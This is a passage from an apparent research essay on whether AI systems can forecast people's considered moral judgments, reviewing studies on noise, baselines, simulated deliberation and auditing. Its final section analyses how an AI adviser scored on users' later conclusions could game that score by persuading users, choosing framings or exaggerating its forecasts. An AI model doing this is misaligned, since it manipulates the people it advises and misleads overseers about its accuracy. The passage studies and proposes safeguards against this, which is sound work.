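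Counting how often people give their most common answer has the opposite fault, because it makes them look more consistent than they are. Someone who chooses between two answers at random six times will, on average, give her most common answer about 66% of the time. This probably affected the results of *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) to some extent. In this larger kidney study, 404 people saw each repeated case six to ten times and departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case.

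Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each participant's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied most than for the steadiest group. A forecaster tested on steady people will therefore look more skilful than one tested on people who waver, so a fair comparison requires testing both forecasters on the same participants.

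Deciding which changes to count as noise is harder. Many of the steadier participants relied more heavily on a few features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which. If the ministry counts a real change of mind as noise, it sets the ceiling too low and excuses a forecaster who should have predicted the change.

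To estimate the noise, the ministry could ask its question twice within a few days of the reflection, placing it among other questions and changing the order of the options. It can't use a ceiling from these studies, because they recorded fairly quick judgments. Participants in the first kidney study typically answered within ten seconds. A judgment that took a month may be much steadier, but that would need checking.

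Noise matters less when forecasting the share of the public that approves, since people who waver in opposite directions cancel out, though only partly. If 70% of people usually approve and everyone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a survey will find 64% approval. A forecaster who wants a good score should predict 64%, even if 70% better describes what people think.

### Harder baselines than no change

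A crude rule may be enough to beat the no-change forecast. For example, a forecaster might have noticed that participants in past polls usually moved a few points towards the views of the experts on the panel. The ministry should therefore enter such rules as competitors. For forecasts about individuals, a good simple rule is to shift each person's first answer part of the way towards the group's average, because an extreme first answer is often partly due to chance.

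Political scientists have developed a more serious competitor, an estimate of what the public would think if it were well informed. They start with a survey that records people's opinions, tests their political knowledge and asks about their background, such as age, income and education. They then fit a statistical model of how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, and use it to predict what each person would say if they had top marks on the knowledge test. For example, if well-informed farmers accept the pig experiment more often than other farmers, the model will shift the less informed farmers' predicted answers towards acceptance.

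In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes a 1996 study that compared actual votes in six American presidential elections with estimates of how fully informed voters would have voted. Actual votes fell about halfway between those estimates and random choice. The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but Bartels found that sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions and found that ignorance can make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

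These estimates describe a public that has never existed, so they should be compared with what happens when real people learn more. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) applied both the statistical method and deliberative polling to the same respondents and found broadly similar results. The change in collective opinion was modest on most issues but substantial on a significant minority. An AI system that can't beat a regression run on the first survey has therefore added little, at least for forecasts of public opinion on policy.

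The method has weaknesses that a good forecaster could exploit. People who know a lot about politics also tend to have different friends and read different newspapers, and adjusting for age and income won't remove all such differences. The method would also be hard to apply to moral questions. The ministry can test people on how pig valves work, but it can't mark their answers right or wrong on whether a pig's death matters as much as a baby's. And a regression can only shift predicted views towards what better-informed people already think, so it can't anticipate the effect of an argument that hardly anyone has heard.

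### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

A forecaster has to learn from examples, and considered judgments can take a long time to produce. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of research. Quick judgments take almost no time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to train algorithms on many quick judgments and a few slow ones to predict the slow ones.

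They gave volunteers two factual tasks. In one, people estimated whether a quantity was above or below a given figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Without looking anything up, they stated a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during another 180. In the other task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, and roughly 70% of the judgments were on the estimation task.

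The algorithms predicted the probability that a particular person would state at the end, and the researchers scored them by mean squared error. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138 on the estimation questions and 0.137 on the political statements. The best algorithm reduced these to 0.098 and 0.123. Its skill, the proportional reduction in error, was therefore about 0.29 on the first task and 0.10 on the second. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgments from the training data, the best algorithms still had a skill of about 0.19 and 0.07. Quick judgments therefore made up for much of the missing data, though skill on the political statements was low to begin with.

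In one comparison, the researchers tested an imaginary forecaster that knew the correct answer to every question and predicted that everyone would give it with complete confidence. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much larger than those from always predicting 50%, because people remained unsure or were wrong. If there were stance-independent moral facts, a moral forecaster who knew them all could fail in the same way.

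Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. People's slow judgments were more accurate than their fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and the two were too similar to leave much change to predict. Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and the better two-thirds of them may all have been equally good at estimating. The most successful algorithm on the full data ignored both who was answering and what the question was about. It based its predictions on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not have predicted answers to a new one.

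The algorithms also couldn't learn much from the text of fewer than 2,500 questions per task. This is much less of a problem now than in 2018, because pretrained language models can predict from a question's text what people will find hard about it. Better models don't fix the other two problems, so a moral dataset still needs questions on which reflection changes people's answers, and many answers from each person, preferably with some questions repeated. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that take more work and allow richer answers than a single probability. They noted that the questions need not have an objective answer, and began collecting researchers' opinions of how useful machine-learning papers were to them, but too few volunteers took part.

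### Auditing a random few

An adviser might make 10,000 moral forecasts a year, and nobody could run a month of reflection for each. Its operator could instead seal all the forecasts, draw 200 of the questions at random, and have the people concerned reflect on those. Because the draw is random, the average score on the 200 is an unbiased estimate of the average on all 10,000. If Brier scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimate will usually be within about 0.035 of the true average. The estimate would be almost exactly as precise if the 200 were drawn from a million forecasts.

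The adviser also has a reason to be honest on every question, since it can't tell which ones the operator will draw. Each forecast has a 2% chance of being scored, and under a proper scoring rule the adviser still gets its best expected score by stating its true probability.

Random auditing often misses rare but terrible forecasts. If 20 of the 10,000 forecasts are terrible, an audit of 200 will miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. The operator can audit a larger share of the forecasts that matter most, such as those about ending medical treatment, and give each of these less weight in the overall average. Random auditing also requires people to agree to reflect before they know what the adviser predicted. If only those with time and an interest in ethics agree, the answered questions are no longer a random sample.

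An audit can check only one method per person. After the nurse has spent two weeks working from cases to principles, she can't start afresh with the principles. The adviser can forecast her answer under both methods, and the operator can randomly assign her to one. Doing this with many people shows how accurate the adviser's forecasts are for each method, though we can't learn what this nurse would have concluded using the other one.

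Some questions can't be drawn for the audit because nobody can run the reflection. The daughter's mother is too ill to take part, people who will be born in 2150 can't be polled, and the ideal target would take unlimited reflection. A good audit score applies to these cases only if the adviser forecasts them as well as the audited ones, and the audit provides no evidence about that. The operator could check whether accuracy declines as reflection lengthens from a week to a month to half a year. If it holds steady, the adviser's forecasts for a year of reflection can probably be trusted, but there would be no data to check an extrapolation to unlimited reflection.

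## How well AI systems predict considered judgments so far

Researchers have tested AI systems on several tasks that resemble the ministry's, and readers can easily mistake success at one for success at another. A system might predict how people will judge the pig experiment on the spot. It might predict how they will judge it after a weekend of briefing and discussion, which is what a moral forecast does. Or it might simulate the weekend by playing all 400 participants and writing what each says.

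An AI system that accurately predicts people's current opinions can still be wrong about how a weekend of deliberation will change them. It can also write a realistic argument between a farmer and a nurse without being able to predict which of them would persuade the group. Forecasting well may not require simulating the participants at all, just as a bookmaker can set odds on a football match without simulating the play.

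### Predicting quick judgments

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training Delphi, an early system for predicting moral judgments, on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers. Given a short description, Delphi returns a verdict. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations outside its training data, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. The verdicts of OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched 60.2% and 79.5% of the time, respectively. Adding some examples to the prompt raised GPT-3 to 82.8%, so part of Delphi's advantage probably came from learning how these particular crowdworkers answer.

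Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to Rawls's 1951 procedure, but Rawls wanted considered judgments from competent judges. Labels for one-line situations are closer to first impressions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that critics also objected that the researchers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgments when it only represented the judgments in its data. An adviser that presented a forecast as a verdict without saying so would deserve the same criticism.

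More recently, researchers have asked general-purpose models about human judgments. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Four models rated the same scenarios, and GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average human rating, or 0.95 on the new scenarios alone.

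A model can have a correlation that high and still make sizeable errors, because ratings that are consistently too extreme can still put the scenarios in the right order. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, so it was typically off by about a point on the nine-point scale. The average ratings of two random halves of the human participants differed by only 0.23 points.

Dillion and colleagues also compared ways of getting a model to predict how much people disagree. One common method is to ask the model for its own rating 500 times and treat the results as if 500 people had answered. This works badly because a model tends to give much the same answer every time. With GPT-5, 54% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another point on the scale to match the real distribution. Asking GPT-5 what share of people would choose each rating reduced that figure to 27%. On a survey about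 family values in 32 countries, released after the model's training ended, the same change cut GPT-4.1's error from 52% to 13% for the countries combined.

Predicting one person is much harder. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of participants in the family survey and asked it to answer as each of them would. Its answers correlated with the participants' own at only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The daughter deciding about a care home could tell an adviser far more about herself than those details.

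GPT-5's confidence in its ratings had almost no relation to how far they were from the human average, so someone seeking moral advice from an AI shouldn't rely on how confident it sounds. GPT-5 was better at predicting which scenarios would divide people. The spread it predicted had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual spread.

Models have done worst on questions that divide people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel that combined several companies' models was off by 22. The models did well when commenters nearly all agreed, but on the most evenly divided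 dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 points and the panel by about 30.

That is a poor result, because if commenters split no more unevenly than 60 to 40, a forecaster who always predicted 50% would be off by at most 10 points. But Russo and colleagues repeatedly asked each model for its own verdict, the same method that did so badly in Dillion and colleagues' comparison. Their study shows that a model's own verdicts are a bad guide to how people split on a close question, but not how well the same model would predict the split if asked for it.

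### Simulating the people

Simulating a deliberation requires a model to simulate its participants, usually by answering as a person described in a short profile would. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared simulated answers from 18 models with real answers from a large American political survey. The models did better than random guessing, but they relied heavily on respondents' party and did much worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Reordering the facts about respondents could change the estimate of public opinion by ten points or more.

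Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found similar problems in South Korea. They had six models answer eight policy questions as 640 fictional Koreans and compared the results with national surveys. Each model's results differed from the survey figures by an average of between 23 and 31 points. One model, GPT-6-sol, also made the simulated people far too alike. On the original survey questions, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices nearly half the time, while two real people did so at most 8% of the time.

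A simulated person must also change their mind as the real person would. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read three Reddit comments on each of three topics: a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale before and after reading. Six models then simulated each participant. When the models had the participant's real starting view, their predictions of the final view were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, and five of the six did not consistently overestimate or underestimate it. All six failed when they also had to guess the starting view.

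Even with the right starting view, the models changed their answers more often than people did, though by smaller amounts. A forecast of no change is exactly right for everyone who keeps their view, so a model loses accuracy when it predicts small shifts for those people. The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues then compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among panelists who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at first, 59.3% after the materials, and 59.2% at the end.

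The researchers built 498 agents for each of six models. Each agent was a copy of the model playing one real respondent to the first survey, and the researchers matched the group to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion. They told each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. Each agent answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. The agents then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming among agents that chose a side.

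| | Before information | After reading | After debate | After monologue | Error after debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 22.3 |
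| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 16.2 |

All six simulated publics decided to halt construction, while the real one decided to resume it. Support for resuming ended between 30.6% and 49.1% in the simulated debates, which is 10 to 29 points too low. The forecast that opinion would not change was off by 2.2 points. Averaging the six models' results would not have helped much, because all six were too low. Their average was 41.5%, nearly 18 points below the real result.

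The no-change forecast was accurate here because the balance between the two sides hardly moved. In Dallas it would have missed some answers by about 40 points. One could also argue that the agents' starting figures were wrong and that only their changes should be scored. Adding each model's change to the panel's real starting figure of 57.0% gives errors ranging from 0.3 points for DeepSeek-V4.1 to 48 points for Qwen-3.8-flash. DeepSeek-V4.1 would then beat the no-change forecast, but one close match among six models could easily be luck, especially since a panel of 471 people has a sampling error of more than two points.

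The panel's steady percentages also leave out everyone who was undecided, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The researchers also let the agents stay undecided. Depending on the model, between 13% and 29% of the agents' answers after the debates would have had to change to match the panel's final split between resuming, halting and undecided. The figure for the no-change forecast is 32.5%, so every model beat it on this measure.

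A forecaster would have done far better than any of them by simply assuming that all the undecided people would make up their minds and split in the same proportions as everyone else. Less than 4% of the answers predicted this way would have had to change. Any AI system that forecasts such polls should have to beat this simple rule too.

### The monologue control

Many of the simulated participants changed sides. To test whether the discussion had caused this, Jang and colleagues ran the Shin-Kori simulation again with each agent cut off from the others. Each agent still spoke three times, but saw only the two summaries and its own earlier statements. If agents had been persuading one another, these monologues should have produced quite different results from the debates. For four of the six models, the monologue and debate results were within 3 points of each other, and the largest difference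 was about 9.

The same thing happened in debates on other policy questions, where each group started with three agents on each side. Depending on the model, 41–50% of agents changed sides in the debates and 39–44% in the monologues. The other agents did have some influence, since the debate and the monologue for individual groups differed somewhat more than two runs of the same monologue did. But most of the changes seem to have come from the models themselves, so a simulated farmer who adopts the nurse's view during a debate may well have adopted it without her.

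About half of GPT-6-sol's agents normally changed sides, but almost none did when a single line at the start of the prompt reminded them which side they were on. In the Shin-Kori simulation, telling each agent its respondent's real first answer raised the final figures to between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took whichever side the prompt gave them. A forecaster could have got much the same benefit from the first survey without running any debates.

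The supposed source of an argument also affected how often GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. When they read an argument against their position with no source, 75% switched. The share was 18% when the prompt attributed the same argument to another participant, and 93% when it attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn. This makes it hard to learn from such agents how a group of strangers would affect each other.

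None of this was obvious from reading the debates. Two other AI models scored the debates for how well speakers justified their views, respected each other and responded to earlier points. Groups in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as high as groups in which nearly half the members did. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated experiments.

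Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments instead. The ministry could run a few hundred before its poll and check them for arguments that the briefing leaves out, though the debates might still miss some. In Russo and colleagues' study, the models' ten most common values made up 82% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for the commenters' ten most common.

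### The forecast nobody has asked for

The Shin-Kori study is good evidence against replacing a public with simulated citizens, but much weaker evidence on whether AI can forecast what a real public will conclude. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the models were small and cheap. They gave each agent five facts about its respondent and two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the real panel had three days with expert presentations, moderators and time for questions.

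More importantly, the models had to play the participants rather than predict the panel's answer. This can matter a lot, since Dillion and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 directly about people's answers halved its error. Other studies also give some reason for optimism about direct forecasts. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts.

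It is too late to test the models by asking them to forecast the Shin-Kori poll, because they might have learned the result in training. When the researchers asked the six models directly what the panel had recommended, all six correctly said it had recommended resuming construction.

Jang and colleagues tried to remove this knowledge by giving the reactors a fictional name. Three models ended up within 2 points of their earlier results, while the others moved 7, 17 and 26 points further from the panel. The researchers reasonably conclude that knowing the outcome doesn't explain why the simulations went wrong. But the real name may have brought some models' results closer to the panel's. The fictional version also still included the real earthquake in Gyeongju and the fact that construction was 28.8% complete, so a model that had seen the case in training might have recognized it anyway.

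Researchers can reduce such contamination, but it is hard to rule out. Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite the Reddit posts in their collection, then discarded every dilemma that still looked as if it came from the forum, leaving 7.2% of the original collection. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models predict the results of 39 papers from their preregistered plans. The study left out papers whose results had already been public and checked whether the models recalled any of the rest, but it could not rule out that some researchers had revised their plans after seeing results. Its findings suggest that such forecasts could be quite useful for making decisions, though predicting the results of an economics experiment is very different from predicting what people would endorse after a weekend of moral argument.

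The clean solution is to forecast polls that have not happened yet. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have had AI systems make sealed, direct forecasts of a deliberative poll. The method does have precedents. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of simulated respondents and cites a benchmark for predicting the results of a very large study before their release.

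To test moral forecasts, researchers could choose several upcoming polls and add questions about right and wrong, such as whether it would be wrong to kill pigs to test heart valves. They would give the questions, the briefing and a description of the event to the strongest available models, with reasoning switched on. Each model would predict the final distribution of answers, first without the results of the opening survey and then with them. The researchers would seal both forecasts before the participants met. They could also have the same models simulate the event, to find out whether that predicts the answers more accurately than asking for a forecast directly.

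Comparing the two forecasts would show what kind of skill the models have. If a model predicts the final answers well without the opening survey but can't beat the no-change forecast when given the survey, it can predict public opinion but can't usefully predict how reflection changes it. The study would need many questions, but one event can supply dozens, as the one in Dallas did.

### Questions with no history

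Success in that experiment might not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Suppose a breeder produces pigs that can't feel pain, and the ministry wants to know whether people would accept testing valves on them. Hardly anyone has discussed this, so a model would have to base its prediction on what people think about other cases.

Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that this kind of extrapolation is harder in ethics than in geography. Truths about geography fit together, so a model that has learned that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York, even if its training text never included that. It can also recognize a false claim about either city because the claim conflicts with other things it has learned. Value pluralists, who think there are many distinct values with no common scale, doubt that ethical truths fit together this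 way. In their view, it can be true both that I ought to tell my friend the truth because honesty matters and that I ought not to because it would be unkind. This conflict doesn't show that either claim is false, so a model can't use it to correct its data. Queloz concludes that if the pluralists are right, a model can't rely on inference to fill gaps in what it has learned about ethics.

Queloz's argument is about moral truths, whereas a forecast is about what people will say. Even if participants' values conflict badly, there is a fact about whether 60% of them will approve of the experiment. Queloz allows that a model could learn to reliably predict what people consider morally relevant, but denies that it could settle what matters most to a particular person in a particular situation, because only that person can make that judgment. The daughter can agree and still want to know what she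 will probably decide.

Forecasters still face a version of the problem. If people decide afresh in each case which value matters more, their judgments about ordinary pigs may reveal little about their judgments on painless ones. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of its examples, so everyday moral judgments must follow patterns that a model can learn from relatively few examples. Dillion and colleagues found that the models' average error was only 0.08 points higher on new scenarios than on old ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the new scenarios were variations on the old ones, and many of Delphi's cases were easy. The models did poorly on divisive Reddit dilemmas, which is closer to what a pluralist would expect, although the way the researchers questioned them may partly explain the results.

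Reflection could make people's answers to unfamiliar questions easier or harder to predict, depending on the procedure. If the nurse on the hospital committee puts principles first, her answer about painless pigs should follow fairly closely from her other answers. If she puts cases first, she may keep some judgments that could not have been predicted from any principle. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one of the two methods, asking them about both ordinary and painless pigs, and checking in which group forecast accuracy falls less on the question about painless pigs.

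## Giving advice without shaping the judgments it is scored on

Moral advice can change what the person receiving it later concludes, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The daughter who asks an AI system about the care home may keep consulting it during the month of reflection, and the system is scored on what she concludes at the end. It can then score well either by predicting her conclusion or by leading her to the one it predicted.

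### When moving people pays better than predicting them

Suppose 70% of people in the daughter's position would endorse the move after a month of reflection. A system that forecasts 70% for each of them has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Its developer could improve the score to 0.17 by making the system better at telling people apart, so that it accurately forecasts 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. The developer could also improve the score to about 0.05 by making the system more persuasive, so that a few well-chosen remarks about falls at night lead 95% of people to endorse the move and the system forecasts 95%.

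The persuasive system is perfectly calibrated, and it can beat the best score possible for a forecaster who doesn't influence people. If people give their usual answer 85% of the time, even a forecaster who knew everyone's usual answer would score no better than about 0.13, because the rest is noise. Persuasion can reduce that noise. So if an adviser scores better than the noise in unadvised people's answers would allow, its operator should suspect influence before exceptional forecasting skill.

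A developer who tries several versions of an AI adviser and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep a persuasive one, even if nobody intended the advice to shape the judgments it is scored on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar effect in a toy model of content recommendation, where some learning methods improved their performance by changing the users whose choices they had to predict.

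Merely reading the forecast may influence the daughter too. Say the system states a probability *r*, and the probability that she endorses the move becomes

*f*(*r*) = 0.7 + *k*(*r* − 0.7)

where *k* is the strength of the forecast's pull on her. The honest forecast is 70%, because it is the only one that remains true once she has read it. But it doesn't get the best score. If *k* is 0.2, the system's expected Brier score is 0.210 when it states 70% and 0.207 when it states 77%, even though the true probability has risen only to 71%. If *k* is 0.4, the best forecast is 100%, which makes her 82% likely to endorse the move and scores 0.18. The exaggeration costs the system some accuracy, but it gains more by making her answer easier to predict. It would exaggerate downwards if she were leaning against the move, so an adviser like this hardens whatever leaning people start with.

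*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took up only about 20–30% of other people's advice. That much influence would be enough to shape the judgments the advice is scored on, even though it is usually taken as evidence of stubbornness.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if the newspaper printed them. But the AI gets the best Brier score by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the actual probability of a run about 95%.

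Better scoring formulas can fix part of this problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two answers. But a formula that only rewards honesty won't stop an adviser from persuading 95% of people and then honestly forecasting 95%.

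### When the way of asking decides the answer

The system may not avoid all this by asking the daughter what she thinks and otherwise staying out of the way. Carlsmith explains that a highly capable AI may be able to tell that a person will give answer A if it presents a question one way and answer B if it presents it another way. Suppose the daughter is 80% likely to endorse the move if the system begins with the risk of falls, and 40% likely if it begins with what her mother used to say about dying at home. Both versions contain the same true facts, but the system's choice between them strongly influences her answer. Asking which she would like to hear first doesn't remove that influence, because the system also has to choose how to present that question.

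A friend giving advice also has to start somewhere, but doesn't know where each starting point would lead. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with consumers, and thinks our understanding of manipulation is too undeveloped to guide these systems. For example, direct brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case.

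The system could toss a coin to decide the order, so that it couldn't pick the more convenient order itself. Its honest forecast would then be 60%. But the daughter's answer would still depend on the coin, so she could hear both versions, several times if necessary. If her answer keeps changing with whatever she heard last, she may not have a settled view to forecast, and an anti-realist can't say that one of the two answers was true all along.

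### How chatbots move opinion

Chatbots can shift people's moral judgments when instructed to. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, randomly assigning each person one that reasoned from moral rules or one that reasoned from consequences. The two groups began with similar views. Afterwards, each had moved towards its chatbot's principles, leaving an average gap of more than 0.9 standard deviations between them. Two weeks later, the gap was still between 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

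In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found changes that lasted two weeks, among 53 young people in Hong Kong. Their chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale unless their first rating was already at the midpoint, and extreme first ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but random assignment to opposing chatbots is a more convincing way to rule it out.

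*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that live conversations with a chatbot or another person did not change people's choices when those choices had real payoffs. This is only a little reassuring, because a moral adviser is scored on what people say they endorse, which is easier to change than what they do.

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied chatbots that nobody had told to persuade. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 people in the United States to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after talking to the model for about ten minutes. A quarter of them talked about travel instead of the proposals. The proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and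 2023, so the researchers could compare how average opinion moved in the chats with how it had moved in the polls.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats. The association was statistically significant for proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and on how AI chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. This suggests that the association is real, but p-values don't measure how strong it is.

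Disagreement fell in the polls but not in the chats. The standard deviation of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, had fallen by 0.13 in the polls, but in the chats it rose by 0.11 on the American policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which would strengthen their initial leanings, but they didn't test this. The chats may not have caused the wider spread, because the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

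DeliberationBench measures influence, not forecasting ability. None of the models had to predict a poll result. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll by mentioning the same facts, without being able to predict the poll's result. A model that forecast polls very well but didn't share its forecasts would have no influence to measure.

Hewitt and colleagues offer the benchmark for monitoring models and say developers should not train models to do well on it. A model might produce the same shifts as a poll by very different means. It might also influence someone for the better by telling them something the poll's participants never heard, and training would then penalize it for departing from the poll. Another good reason to agree with them is that a developer who rewarded a model for matching known poll results would be training it to persuade users of a list of conclusions,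 as the persuasive adviser does.

### Safeguards and their gaps

One safeguard is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a system of this kind, called a counterfactual oracle, whose reward depends on what would happen if no one saw its answer. The operator of a moral adviser could pick one request in twenty at random, withhold the advice, and score only those forecasts. The adviser would then gain nothing by steering people, because the people whose judgments were used for scoring would not have seen its advice.

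This means that one person in twenty gets no advice, perhaps when they need it, and that the record shows only how well the adviser predicts people it hasn't advised. If 70% of them endorse the move but 80% of those who read the advice do, the adviser could score perfectly even though its advice raised endorsement by ten points. The operator can measure that shift by comparing the two groups, and should publish it next to the score. Sealing removes only the incentive to influence people that comes from scoring. A company that sells advertising to care homes would still have a financial incentive to favor the move.

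An adviser can also make its forecast conditional on what happens next. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid cases that prompts a government to impose social distancing, so that few cases occur. There may be no correct single forecast, but a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be correct. The adviser could likewise tell the daughter that she is 80% likely to endorse the move if she first hears about falls and 40% likely if she first hears about her mother's wishes.

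Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail here, because a forecaster may gain by influencing which condition occurs. An honest adviser would expect a Brier score of 0.16 if the daughter heard about falls first and 0.24 if she heard about her mother's wishes first. Lower scores are better, so the adviser would benefit from her hearing about falls first. The order therefore has to be chosen by someone else or by a coin flip.

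Another safeguard is to score the adviser against the judgments of people who have had no exposure to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar standard for systems that recommend content, where changes in people's preferences could count as safe if they would have happened without the system. Withholding one piece of advice from the daughter isn't enough, since she may have talked to chatbots for years before asking about her mother.

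People who have never used an AI adviser may differ from people who have, and they are becoming hard to find. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. AI can also influence people who don't use it, through friends, doctors and journalists who do. Once it has shaped everyone's opinions, only old data will provide a comparison group free of its influence. Three of the four polls behind DeliberationBench are valuable because they took place before ChatGPT's release, but old polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out immigration because the relevant facts had changed.

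Researchers could instead compare people who use different advisers. That would reveal an adviser with unusual effects, but not a bias that all advisers share. For example, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models moved opinion, but all six could still have pushed people the same way.

If other people write the briefing, the adviser can't choose the facts that will decide its score. A ministry can appoint a committee to write it, though the members may use AI to draft the text. The daughter won't have a committee, and even if she had an independent briefing, she could ask the adviser for its opinion of the contents, which could influence her judgment.

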